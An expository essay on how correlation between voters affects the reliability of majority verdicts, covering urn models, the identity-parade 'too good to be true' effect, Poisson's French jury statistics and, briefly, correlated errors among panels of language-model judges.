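The average correlation across all pairs of voters matters because strong correlations among acquaintances reduce the effective number of votes much less than weak correlations between everyone. Suppose each of ten million voters has a correlation of 0.5 with 100 acquaintances and none with anyone else. The effective number of votes is 10 million/51, or about 196,000. If instead every pair of voters has a correlation of 0.01 because they all saw the same broadcast, the effective number is 100. Pivato's condition fails in the second case because the correlation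 created by a broadcast that reaches everyone does not shrink as the population grows.

Pivato also summarises two urn models that Sven Berg and Ladha studied in the 1990s. In a Pólya urn, each voter draws a ball marked "right" or "wrong" and returns it with extra balls of the same kind, so early opinions attract later ones. If the urn starts with 99 right and 81 wrong balls, and each voter adds 20, every voter has competence 0.55 and any two votes have a correlation of 0.1. As more people vote, the share voting correctly settles at a random value that follows the beta distribution in the tables. Berg and Ladha showed that a large group does not become infallible in this model, but it is still more reliable than one person. In this example, its majority is right with probability 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a single voter. If voters instead keep the balls they draw, each right vote makes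 the next slightly less likely, and large majorities do become reliable.

In small committees, correlation can make a majority worse than a single member. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, use a model in which every pair of jurors has the same correlation and there is no further dependence among three or more. For three jurors, their formula simplifies to

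probability that the majority is right = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3ρ)

If the correlation ρ between jurors' votes exceeds one third, the majority is less reliable than one juror acting alone. Adding jurors can also make the majority less reliable. When each juror is right 70% of the time and ρ = 0.25, three jurors reach the right verdict with probability 0.721 and five with probability 0.705. Without correlation, these probabilities would be 0.784 and 0.837.

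The pairwise model cannot describe a referendum, because its probabilities are valid only if ρ is below about 2/(n − 1), which is two in ten million for ten million voters. Kaniovski and Zaigraev recommend it for committees and expert groups. Even there, the results depend on what is assumed about correlations among three or more votes. For example, a majority of three jurors with p = 0.55 and ρ = 1/3 is right with probability 0.558 if their votes follow the beta distribution, and 0.55 in the pairwise model.

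The same paper adds learning over time. Jurors become more competent as they study the case but also drift towards consensus. With the paper's baseline settings, a jury of three or five eventually does worse than one person who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can do better.

Peleg and Zamir (2009), in *On Bayesian-Nash Equilibria Satisfying the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, allow any pattern of dependence between votes. They give sufficient conditions and two necessary conditions for large majorities to become infallible, and a complete solution when the voters are interchangeable. In that case, de Finetti's theorem suggests that a large majority is almost certainly right only if the voters' common competence is certain to be above one half, which is Laplace's floor.

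Strategic voting need not make majorities less reliable. *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (Peleg and Zamir, 2010), a later version of the paper, shows that if some fixed way of voting would make large majorities reliable, some equilibrium does too. The result relies on McLennan's 1998 theorem that any set of strategies that gives a group with shared aims its best chance of being right is an equilibrium, even when the members' information is correlated. The result doesn't show that real voters will find that equilibrium.

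### Negative correlation and diversity

Correlation can also make a majority more reliable. Suppose three reviewers have different blind spots, each covering a third of cases, and every case falls into exactly one of them. Each reviewer is right two-thirds of the time, but the majority is always right, by 2–1. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right only 74% of the time. Condorcet's formula, which assumes independence, would give the majority in a 2–1 vote only a 0.67 probability of being right.

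Arrhenius and Markström describe the same effect for any odd number of voters. If exactly a bare majority votes correctly every time, and every possible bare majority is equally likely to be the correct one, a court of 1,001 judges always splits 501–500 and the majority is always right. Laplace's formula gives that majority little better than an even chance of being right. The number of right votes never varies, so σ² is zero and Ladha's bound correctly gives 1, although Arrhenius and Markström present the case as one in which the bound falls to zero as the group grows.

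The encyclopedia entry treats negative correlation as the extreme form of diversity. Equally competent voters can still be diverse, because they may be reliable for different reasons. Votes should therefore be less correlated on a committee whose members have different training and read different sources than on one whose members all trained together. Negative correlation increases the effective number of votes, so with ρ = −0.05, 12 votes are worth about 27 independent ones.

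Large electorates cannot gain much from negative correlation between votes. The variance of a total cannot be negative, so the average correlation among n voters cannot fall below −1/(n − 1). That limit is −0.09 for 12 voters but practically zero for ten million. Some pairs of voters in a large electorate may be negatively correlated, but on average voters are at best about independent.

Discussion makes voters less diverse, but it usually makes each of them more competent. Suppose three jurors each hold one independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time. If they share their clues and each votes with the majority of the clues, every juror is right with probability 0.784, the same probability that their majority would have been right without discussion. Their unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous vote cast without sharing clues, so a 3–0 verdict is right with probability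 0.784 instead of 0.927.

In a large electorate, diversity can help only by reducing a positive correlation between votes, but the gain can be substantial. In the beta model, with each voter's average competence fixed at 0.55, reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the probability that a 60% majority is right from 0.59 to 0.98.

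## When near-unanimity lowers confidence

In almost every model so far, one more vote for an answer made that answer more probable, provided the group stayed the same size. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, describe a case where agreement first strengthens a verdict and then weakens it. This can happen if there is even a small chance that a fault in the whole procedure pushes everyone towards the same answer. Many honest but fallible voters will rarely all agree, so a long run of agreement begins to look like a product of the fault.

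The main example is the identity parade, in which police show a witness a suspect among several other people, called fillers, and ask the witness to pick out the culprit.

### Two ways to be unanimous

Suppose n witnesses view a parade separately and all of them pick the suspect. In a fair parade, each witness picks him with probability a if he is guilty and b if he is innocent. But with probability β the parade is biased, perhaps because the fillers look nothing like the description or because an officer hints at the right choice. Each witness then picks the suspect with probability w, whether he is guilty or not. The n identifications can come from a fair parade or a biased one, so the probabilities of the two routes add up:

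likelihood ratio = [(1 − β)a^n + βw^n] / [(1 − β)b^n + βw^n]

If β is zero, the ratio is (a/b)^n, as for any independent votes. If β is above zero and w is larger than a and b, then w^n shrinks more slowly than a^n or b^n as witnesses are added, so the identical βw^n terms in the numerator and denominator eventually dominate. The ratio then returns toward 1, and the probability of guilt returns toward the prior.

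For a fair parade, Gunn and colleagues use an experiment in which 48% of subjects failed to pick out the culprit when he was present, so a = 0.52. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody anyway. If those mistakes fall evenly on six people, an innocent suspect is picked with probability b = 0.133. They assume that w is 0.9 and the prior is even. These figures give the probability that a suspect whom every witness picked is guilty:

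| Witnesses, all agreeing | Parade certainly fair | 0.01% chance of bias | 1% chance of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.977 | 0.585 |
| 13 | above 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.519 |

If there is a 1% chance that the identity parade is biased, confidence peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. After ten identifications, the probability that the parade was biased has risen from 1% to 83%. If the initial chance of bias is one in ten thousand, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten identifications are weaker evidence than three.

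The peak comes soon after bias overtakes honest error as the likelier way for an innocent suspect to be picked by everyone. At a 1% chance of bias, two witnesses pick an innocent suspect in a fair parade with probability 0.018 and in a biased one with probability 0.008 (counting the chance that each kind of parade occurs). With three witnesses the figures are 0.002 and 0.007. Setting the slope of the likelihood ratio to zero, and dropping a term that is small once several witnesses agree, gives

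witnesses at the peak ≈ log[((1 − β)/β) × log(a/b)/log(w/a)] / log(w/b)

The peak is at 2.9 witnesses for a 1% chance of bias and 5.3 for a 0.01% chance. It depends on the chance of bias, β, only through a logarithm, so making biased parades ten times rarer moves it by about 1.2 witnesses.

The prior changes the height of the peak but not its position. With a prior of 0.2 and a 1% chance of bias, the probability of guilt peaks at 0.79, then falls back to 0.2 as more witnesses agree. Press reports said the probability falls to that of a random guess, which is true only because the example they covered starts from an even prior.

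### Why some dissent helps

The same formula works for a divided tally if each term also includes the probability of the dissenting votes. For ten witnesses:

| Witnesses who pick the suspect | Parade certainly fair | 1% chance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.9996 | 0.995 |
| 8 of 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.967 |
| 9 of 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.815 |
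| 10 of 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.585 |

Six identifications from ten witnesses are strong evidence of guilt because a fair parade with an innocent suspect produces only one or two, and a biased parade produces about nine. The probability of guilt is 0.585 if all ten witnesses identify the suspect, but 0.815 if one doesn't, since a biased parade would probably have led that witness to identify the suspect too.

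Gunn and colleagues use this to defend an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, heard ordinary capital cases with 23 judges. Conviction took at least 13 votes, but according to the Talmud, a defendant was acquitted if all the judges found him guilty. Gunn and colleagues model the court using estimates for modern juries, with each judge voting to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. They assume that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. With a 1% chance of bias and a 50% prior probability of guilt, the probability that a convicted defendant is guilty is 0.59 after a 23–0 vote, 0.79 after 22–1, 0.95 after 21–2 and 0.99 after 20–3. The rule therefore blocks the least reliable conviction but still allows one at 22–1. They acknowledge that the exact figures are unreliable because judges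 talk to one another.

The historical reading is also open to doubt. The Talmud's stated reason is that the court must put off sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points in the defendant's favour. A reader commenting on *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objects that scholars generally take the passage to mean that a court should stay open to new evidence, and that it did not treat unanimous verdicts as wrong. The stated reason fits this reading at least as well, since it suggests a worry that nobody has yet made the case for the defence, which is a different fault from a biased trial.

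### What the fall depends on

Further identifications can lower the probability of guilt only if biased witnesses pick the suspect more often than honest witnesses pick a guilty suspect (w > a). If biased witnesses picked the suspect less than 52% of the time, every further identification would raise the probability. At w = 0.6 and a 1% chance of bias, the probability peaks at 0.979 with five witnesses and is still 0.961 with ten. The steep decline in the first table depends on the assumption that w is 0.9.

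*Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince* similarly objects that the paper has no data on real parades and that its conclusion probably relies on an independence assumption. One commenter doubts that parades ever have enough witnesses for the effect to matter. This objection is weaker because, at a 1% chance of bias, confidence starts to fall with the fourth witness. Gunn and colleagues suspect that real failure rates are higher than 1%. They also acknowledge that real bias comes in degrees, and that the result depends heavily on how those degrees are distributed.

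How easy the question is matters as much as the rate of bias. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something pushes each of 12 jurors to vote guilty 90% of the time. If unbiased jurors are right 55% of the time, this possibility lowers the probability that a 12–0 guilty verdict is right from 0.917 to 0.55, because such jurors almost never all agree. If they are right 99% of the time, the probability is 0.997, because they agree on most cases anyway. If we know only that they are better than chance and, like Laplace, treat every accuracy from 50% to 100% as equally likely, it is 0.98. The probability that the 507–493 verdict is right stays at 0.943 for p = 0.55, since a bias this strong would have produced about 900 votes for one side.

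Computer tests for prime numbers are an extreme case of an easy question. The Rabin–Miller test always passes a prime number and catches a composite one at least 75% of the time, so programmers repeat it until the chance of missing a composite is below 2^−128. Gunn and colleagues estimate that, over a month, the chance of a memory error making the program pass every number is about 2.6 in 10 trillion, more than 2^80 times the risk the programmers accepted. Extra passes don't lower confidence, because a real prime passes every time, but confidence stops rising once a composite is more likely to pass because of a faulty computer than by chance.

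The other requirement is that the biased procedure gives the same answer whatever the truth is. Gunn and colleagues show what happens without this requirement, using the example of a Roman pot that laboratory tests trace to either Britain or Italy. Some pots contain a contaminant that can spoil the tests. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, a long run of "British" results leads to a probability of 0.8, rather than 0.5, that the pot is British. If the tests are merely less accurate on contaminated pots, confidence falls and later climbs towards 1.

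Two similar changes can be made to the identity parade. In the first, 1% of parades go wrong because every witness follows a detective, who is right about the suspect 90% of the time. In the second, 1% are suggestive, but the witnesses still use their own memories a little, and pick a guilty suspect 95% of the time and an innocent one 85% of the time. The probability of guilt is then:

| Witnesses, all agreeing | Bias unrelated to guilt | Witnesses follow a detective who is right 90% of the time | Suggestive parade, some memory left |
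|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.946 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.978 | 0.910 |
| 10 | 0.585 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| 30 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.966 |

With the detective, unanimity is always at least as strong evidence as the detective's own opinion, whereas for juries with shared evidence the corresponding limit was a maximum. In the suggestive parade, the probability that the majority is right is lowest at ten witnesses, then rises and exceeds its earlier peak once there are 26.

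Some shared causes of agreement are harmless. A commenter on the blog imagines 100 eyewitnesses and two possible culprits, one blond and one black-haired. If all 100 name the blond man, they may all have relied on his hair, but hair colour is a good guide when only two people could have done it, so honest witnesses would all agree.

### When agreement shows competence

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann reached the opposite conclusion in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). According to Romeijn and Atkinson, Bovens and Hartmann shared Laplace's concern that Condorcet's formula gives a small unanimous jury no more weight than a large divided one with the same margin. They added a positive correlation between votes, and in their model the small unanimous jury makes the verdict more credible than the large divided one does. Romeijn and Atkinson say this successfully accounts for a common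 intuition, but note that the modeller has to choose in advance the parameters that set the strength of the effect.

A simple model of this kind shows why agreement can count in the jurors' favour. Suppose a case is equally likely to be clear, so that each juror is right 80% of the time, or too hard, so that each juror guesses at random. A 12–0 vote raises the probability that the case was clear from 0.5 to 0.993, and the verdict is right with probability 0.996. A 112–100 vote makes it almost certain that the jurors were guessing, so the verdict is right with probability 0.50. Agreement is evidence against guessing because random guesses tend to split the vote. Agreement among biased witnesses is not reassuring in this way, because their bias makes them agree.

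The two results are compatible, and an observer can allow for both guessing and shared bias. If the jurors in this example also have a 1% chance of a bias that makes each of them vote guilty 90% of the time, the probability that a 12–0 guilty verdict is right falls from 0.996 to 0.93. A 1% chance of bias lowers confidence in a unanimous verdict far more than a 50% chance that everyone was guessing. Anyone assessing such a verdict should therefore think less about whether the jurors were competent and more about what could have pushed them all the same way, such as a leading question, a missing witness for the defence, or fear of voting against the chair.

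How people influence one another can determine which reading of a near-unanimous vote fits. Romeijn and Atkinson suspect small juries of groupthink because jurors may adjust their views to match their neighbors', and in a jury of 10 everyone sits close to everyone else. Groupthink is a much less plausible explanation if the jurors voted before they talked.

### An experiment with misleading signals

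People find this kind of reasoning hard. Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2020), in *Too Good to be True*, the plan they registered before collecting data, describe a game in which players guess whether an urn is red or blue. The two colours are equally likely, and three of the five balls in the urn match its colour. In the simple version, players get three independent draws. In the misleading version, the draws are ordinary if the urn is blue. If it is red, there is a 50% chance that all three balls shown are blue. (The plan also swaps the colours for some players.)

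| Balls seen | Probability of blue, simple version | Probability of blue, misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blue | 0.771 | 0.289 |
| 2 blue, 1 red | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 1 blue, 2 red | 0.400 | 0.571 |
| 3 red | 0.229 | 0.372 |

Three blue balls now make red the better guess, because the misleading signals occur only when the answer they point to is wrong. In the biased parade, by contrast, unanimity only loses its value. Mixed draws favour blue more than before, since a single red ball means that the draws were ordinary, and ordinary draws happen only half as often with a red urn as with a blue one. Always guessing the majority colour is right 49% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin, while the best strategy is right 68% of the time.

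Some players decided alone after seeing all three balls. Others worked in groups of three. Each member saw one ball, could announce its colour or keep it private, and then voted by simple majority. In some treatments, certain players earned more for a correct answer of one colour than of the other. Each person played six rounds without feedback. The plan was to recruit 1,900 people online, with 100 in each of four individual treatments and 300 in each of five group treatments. In one group treatment, members could also send written messages. *Too Good to be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2024), an addition to the plan, describes a further treatment with 300 people in which every group member saw all three balls and could discuss them. This treatment was meant to separate the difficulty of pooling information from the difficulty of reasoning about it.

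Participants did poorly overall, and groups differed only slightly from individuals in accuracy (*Too Good to Be True*, Management Science, 2026). Sasahara and colleagues say participants often made the mistake of treating correlated signals as independent. The planned samples gave about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point gap between two treatments, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for one kind of group. Still, it gives no reason to expect a committee to notice a suspicious unanimity that its members would miss alone.

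Groups with conflicting interests were more honest in the misleading version than in the simple one, as the theory predicted. Two of the three members earned 25 for a correct "blue" and 15 for a correct "red", so they preferred to guess blue when its probability exceeded 0.375. In the simple version, one blue ball and two red ones gave blue a probability of 0.4, so these two members wanted to guess blue, while the neutral member wanted to guess red and had a reason to hide a blue ball. In the misleading version, no combination gave a probability between 0.375 and 0.5, so all three members wanted the same guess and nobody gained by lying.

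### Panels that are all wrong

Someone who consults several AI advisers faces the same problem, because a unanimous wrong answer looks the same as a unanimous right one. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong about once in 20 million questions, so a unanimous answer from them is almost certainly correct.

Shared errors make all-wrong panels much more common. In the same paper's simulations, hidden normal variables with a common component decide whether each adviser is right. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. (The correlation between the votes themselves is somewhat lower.)

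Correlation also makes all-right panels more common, which reduces the effect. At the higher correlation, all 14 advisers are right on about 20% of questions and all are wrong on about 1.5%, so a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.93. That is below the near-certainty that independence would imply, but well above the 0.7 for a single adviser. Confidence falls less than in the biased parade because the influences the advisers share here lead them to the right answer more often than to the wrong one.

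A user who puts the same question to one model many times has less protection. The samples may be independent, but the model may usually get that question wrong. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time, 14 samples all agree on the wrong answer 23% of the time. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time is unanimously right just as often, and the user sees the same 14–0 in both cases.

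## Estimating competence and correlation from voting records

Every formula for interpreting a tally needs values for the voters' competence, the prior and the correlation between votes, none of which an observer can get from the tally. The observer can look for them in other votes by similar people on similar questions. Poisson argued in 1835 that this is the only adequate source, because anyone who calculates the chance of error in a single verdict has to assume something about the jurors, and can get nearly any answer by choosing the assumption. Over thousands of verdicts, the irregularities average out and the proportion of convictions becomes steady enough to use in calculations.

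### Poisson's two equations

In *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), Poisson used the French government's yearly figures to compare jury convictions before and after a change in the law. From 1825 to 1830 a jury could convict with seven votes out of twelve, but in 1831 it needed eight. Under the old rule juries convicted 25,777 of 42,300 accused people, or 60.9%, and the yearly rate stayed between 59.3% and 62.2%. In 1831 they convicted 4,098 of 7,606, or 53.9%. If only the rule changed, the difference of 7.06 percentage points is the share of accused people whom juries used to convict by exactly 7–5.

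He could check this figure because the government also counted the 7–5 convictions that went to the court's five judges. There were 1,911 of these in 26,883 cases, or 7.11%.

Both shares depend on the jurors' competence p and on the prior probability of guilt r:

share convicted by exactly 7–5 = 792 × [r p^7 (1 − p)^5 + (1 − r)(1 − p)^7 p^5]

share convicted by 7–5 or more = r × (chance that at least 7 of 12 jurors are right) + (1 − r) × (chance that at least 7 are wrong)

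The number 792 counts the ways of choosing the five dissenters. Better jurors split 7–5 less often, so the share of narrow convictions mostly determines p, and the overall conviction rate then determines r. Poisson solved the equations by trial and error, for all crimes together and for two kinds of crime separately:

| 1825–1830 | Accused | Convicted | Convicted by 7–5 | Competence p | Prior r | Chance that a 7–5 conviction is wrong |
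|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 42,300 | 60.9% | 7.1% | 0.749 | 0.639 | 0.06 |
| Crimes against the person | 11,016 | 47.8% | 11.5% | 0.679 | 0.535 | 0.16 |
| Crimes against property | 31,284 | 65.6% | 5.2% | 0.777 | 0.674 | 0.04 |

The last column uses Condorcet's formula with the prior restored. For all crimes, the prior odds of guilt are 1.77 to 1, and a margin of two multiplies them by (0.749/0.251)², or 8.9, giving odds of about 16 to 1. Laplace's formula gave a 0.29 chance of error for any 7–5 verdict. On Poisson's figures, a narrow conviction for theft is about a quarter as likely to be wrong as one for assault.

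Wider majorities were safer still. In 1831, when juries needed eight votes, about 1.9% of convictions for crimes against the person were wrong, which is 14 of the 743. (The book has "almost 5", because Poisson multiplied the risk per accused person by the number of people convicted.)

The five judges upheld 1,597 of the 1,911 narrow convictions and overturned 314. Poisson had calculated that they would have overturned 291 if they had been exactly as reliable as the jurors. From this small difference, he estimated a judge's competence at 0.736, almost the same as a juror's. He also estimated that about one in a hundred of the upheld convictions was wrong.

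As in Laplace's figures, a "wrong" conviction here is one based on too little proof. The prior r is therefore the probability that the evidence against an accused person meets the jurors' standard of proof, and it changes when that standard changes. In Belgium, panels of five judges tried criminal cases until 1830, and they convicted about 83% of the accused in 1826–1829. Juries then took over and convicted about 60% in 1832–1834. In this model, the conviction rate cannot exceed r when r is above one half, so r must have been above 0.83 under the judges. It was about 0.64 for France and for the new Belgian juries. Poisson explained the fall by supposing that jurors demanded stronger proof.

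He also defined a correct decision as the one that a court made up of every citizen on the jury list would reach, so his probabilities don't count a mistake that the whole list would make as an error.

### The jurors' common influences

Poisson assumed that the twelve votes were independent. His translator, Oscar Sheynin, points out that Poisson never mentioned dependence between jurors. Antoine Augustin Cournot took up the problem in 1838 and again in an 1843 book, which severely criticised Poisson. Henri Poincaré later compared people deciding together to Panurge's sheep, which follow one another into the sea in Rabelais's story.

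John Stuart Mill, in his *System of Logic* (1843), called the application of probability to jury verdicts "the real opprobrium of mathematics". He objected to reasoning from a wide average to particular cases. A judge might be right more often than not over all cases but usually wrong in the difficult ones, where the choice of tribunal matters most. Whatever misled one judge, such as a common prejudice, would probably mislead most of the others too, so adding judges could make a wrong decision more likely.

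We cannot refute these critics with the French data, because a model with correlated votes fits the data about as well as Poisson's does. Suppose that competence varies from case to case according to a beta distribution with a mean of 0.75 and a correlation between votes of 0.2, and that the prior probability of guilt is 0.70. Juries then convict 60.9% of the accused with seven or more votes, and 6.9% by 7–5. The average juror is as reliable as in Poisson's model, but 20% of the 7–5 convictions are wrong, compared with 6% in his model, and 6% of all convictions are wrong, compared with 0.8%.

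The two models also predict different rates of unanimity before discussion. About 3% of juries should be unanimous if jurors vote independently, and about 20% in the correlated model, but the French government did not publish that number. The referrals to the judges are only weak evidence for independence. The judges upheld 84% of the narrow convictions, whereas the correlated model predicts about 66% if judges found the same cases hard as jurors did. But Belgian judges convicted 83% of everyone who came before them, and French judges as severe as that would have upheld about 84% of the narrow convictions even if they learned nothing from the case.

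In an 1889 textbook, Joseph Bertrand called Mill unfair to mathematics but was just as critical of the people who had applied it. He compared Condorcet, Laplace and Poisson to a man who weighs copper and sells it as gold, and said the scales were not to blame.

Later models answer part of this criticism. Models with correlated competence allow for Cournot's common influences and for Mill's difficult cases, in which most judges are wrong. Models with separate competences for guilty and innocent defendants address Bienaymé's complaint that jurors treat the two differently. But each addition brings another unknown, and Bertrand's point still applies to all of these models because the French records do not show whether any convicted person was guilty.

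### American first ballots

Most American juries must be unanimous, so their final verdicts are weak evidence of how the jurors first saw the case. Solomon (1983), in *Jury Size and Jury Verdicts*, describes work he did in the 1970s with the statistician Alan Gelfand, using first ballots instead. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had reconstructed the first ballots of 225 twelve-person juries in *The American Jury* (1966). Gelfand and Solomon fitted Poisson's model to these by finding the values of p and r that make the observed ballots most probable. This gave a competence p of 0.88 and a prior r of 0.69. Two other fitting methods gave competences of 0.84 and 0.90.

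In a model that lets competence differ between guilty and innocent defendants, jurors voted correctly on 86% of the guilty and 92% of the innocent. This small difference is in the direction Bienaymé expected.

Solomon asks whether American jurors are more sophisticated than their French predecessors, who scored 0.75. The model fits the first ballots too badly to support the comparison:

| First ballot | Juries observed | Juries expected if p = 0.88 and r = 0.69 |
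|---|---|---|
| 12 votes for guilt | 43 | 33 |
| 7 to 11 for guilt | 105 | 122 |
| 6–6 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 1 to 5 for guilt | 41 | 55 |
| 0 for guilt | 26 | 15 |

Ten juries split evenly, but independent jurors of this competence would do so in about one case in 780. Unanimous ballots are also more common than they would be if jurors voted independently. Correlated votes produce this pattern because some cases are clear to nearly everyone and others are hard for everyone.

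A beta distribution with a mean competence of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.14 fits much better, with 69 unanimous ballots (as observed) and 7 even splits. Under this model the first-ballot majority is wrong in 3.5% of cases, compared with about one in 6,000 for independent jurors with p = 0.88. With an even prior, the majority in a 7–5 first ballot is right with probability 0.73 in the correlated model and 0.98 in the independent one.

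Gelfand and Solomon used their estimates to compare juries of six with juries of twelve, which mattered because the US Supreme Court had allowed six-person juries in 1970. The result depended heavily on what they assumed about deliberation. If the first-ballot majority always decides the verdict, the error rates for six jurors are about twenty times those for twelve. A later version used experiments with mock juries to estimate the chance that a minority wins the others over. In that version, about 2.2% of convictions by twelve jurors were wrong, compared with 3.3% by six. For acquittals, the figures were 6.2% and 14%. Nearly all the wrongful convictions by twelve jurors in this version come from the assumed deliberation, because the first ballot is hardly ever wrong.

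Kaye (1980), in *Mathematical Models and Legal Realities*, lists the assumptions behind these calculations and argues that they may introduce serious errors. He offers a more plausible model, but it is intractable. He adds that even an accurate model gives an average, so a policymaker who relies on it may overlook important differences between kinds of case. Mill had made a similar complaint.

### Right 60% of the time, or wrong 60% of the time

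Poisson noticed a deeper problem with his equations: if a prior r and a competence p fit the data, then 1 − r and 1 − p fit them equally well. For property crimes he chose a prior of 0.674 and a competence of 0.777, but his equations would give the same conviction rates if only 32.6% of the accused had been convictable and each juror had been right 22.3% of the time. In that case, a conviction by at least eight votes would lower the probability of guilt from 0.326 to less than 0.001.

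Voting records alone can't show whether voters are right 60% of the time or wrong 60% of the time, because both produce the same tallies if the correct answers are reversed. Poisson chose the solution in which a voter is right more than half the time because he thought it the reasonable one in ordinary times, though he suggested that the other might be correct for the tribunals of the French Revolution. Gelfand and Solomon also searched only above one half, because they found anything lower hard to believe of American society. Both choices are versions of Laplace's assumption that a voter is right at least half the time.

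Knowing who voted which way gives more information, but it does not remove this ambiguity. Poisson worked out the equations for a court of three judges who sit together on many cases. If two independent judges with competences p₁ and p₂ agree on a fraction A₁₂ of cases, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, whose agreement rates give three equations for the judges' three unknown competences. In one of Poisson's examples, the judges are right 80%, 60% and 60% of the time. The best judge agrees with each colleague on 56% of cases, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. If p₁ is the best judge's competence, these rates give (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.12 × 0.12/0.04 = 0.36, so p₁ is 0.8 or 0.2. The agreement rates alone cannot determine which value is correct, but once one judge's competence is known, the others' follow.

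Correlation is a more serious problem here, because the method counts every agreement as evidence of competence. Two people who are each right half the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.25, agree on 62.5% of questions. Two independent voters who are each right 75% of the time agree equally often. An observer who assumes independence would therefore mistake guessers who read the same newspaper for competent judges.

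If competence varies from case to case, voting records are even more ambiguous. We can learn from ballots in how many cases 80% of potential jurors would vote guilty, but not in how many of those cases the defendant was innocent and the evidence misleading. We therefore can't determine from tallies alone how often the 52% side of a close referendum is right rather than the 48% side.

### Known answers

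The simplest way to break the tie is to test the voters on questions whose answers are known from another source. For juries, researchers have mostly had to use the trial judge's opinion instead. Kalven and Zeisel studied 3,576 trials. In 3% of them the jury convicted a defendant the judge would have acquitted, and in 19% it acquitted a defendant the judge would have convicted. Solomon compares these percentages with his model's error rates for convictions and acquittals, although the percentages are shares of all trials. Since juries acquitted in only about a third of the trials, the judge would have convicted nearly three in five of the people they acquitted.

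The judge's opinion is a poor measure of whether the jury was right. The judge and jurors heard the same witnesses, so a lying witness may deceive them all, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal the error. The judge may also require less proof, as the Belgian judges seem to have done. A study of trials in Birmingham, England, in 1975–1976, which Solomon also cites, added the views of police, prosecution and defence lawyers. It suggested that more than 5% of convictions and more than 36% of acquittals were mistaken.

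Where checked answers exist, the observer needs many of them. If a shared influence makes the majority wrong on one question in ten, the group still has about a 4% chance of being right 30 times in a row. The questions must also resemble the one at issue. To judge whether a 52% majority is better than a coin toss, the observer needs past votes that were close, because a long record of correct landslides is weak evidence about close votes.

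### The surprisingly popular answer

Voters can sometimes supply the missing information if asked how they expect others to vote. The psychologist Dražen Prelec, with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, published a method based on this in 2017. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

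Their best-known example is the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they too expect most others to say yes. So the correct answer, "no", gets more votes than people predicted.

The reasoning works for any group that leans one way. In the earlier example, voters say yes to 90% of true propositions and 70% of false ones, with an even prior. Someone who votes yes gives the proposition a probability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, and so expects 81% of people to vote yes. Someone who votes no gives it 0.25 and expects 75%. If the proposition is false, 70% vote yes, which is below everyone's prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular even though 70% voted yes. If the proposition is true, 90% vote yes, which is above everyone's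 prediction.

This happens because each voter is unsure which case she is in and predicts a share between 70% and 90%, while the real share is either 70% or 90%. The average prediction is about 80%, close to this group's break-even share of 81%. An observer would normally need the group's record to find the break-even share, but here the average prediction approximates it.

Prelec and his colleagues tried the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions (which dermatologists classed as benign or malignant) and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Some people already knew the answers to those questions, but in a 2020 paper Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the method on predictions of football and basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions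 when the participants had demonstrated expertise.

The weaker result on forecasts is to be expected, given how the method works. It succeeds on Philadelphia because an informed minority knows both the answer and why others get it wrong. If a false report has deceived everybody, nobody predicts that others will be misled, so the predictions contain the same error as the votes. The method replaces the observer's assumption that p is above one half with the voters' beliefs about each other, which can also be mistaken.

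### How much correlated judges are worth

Correlation is convenient to measure in language models because researchers can ask them all the same thousand questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The models' average accuracy was about 68%, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. By the formula for effective votes, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

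The majority of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have had a majority that was right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. When at least one model dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time.

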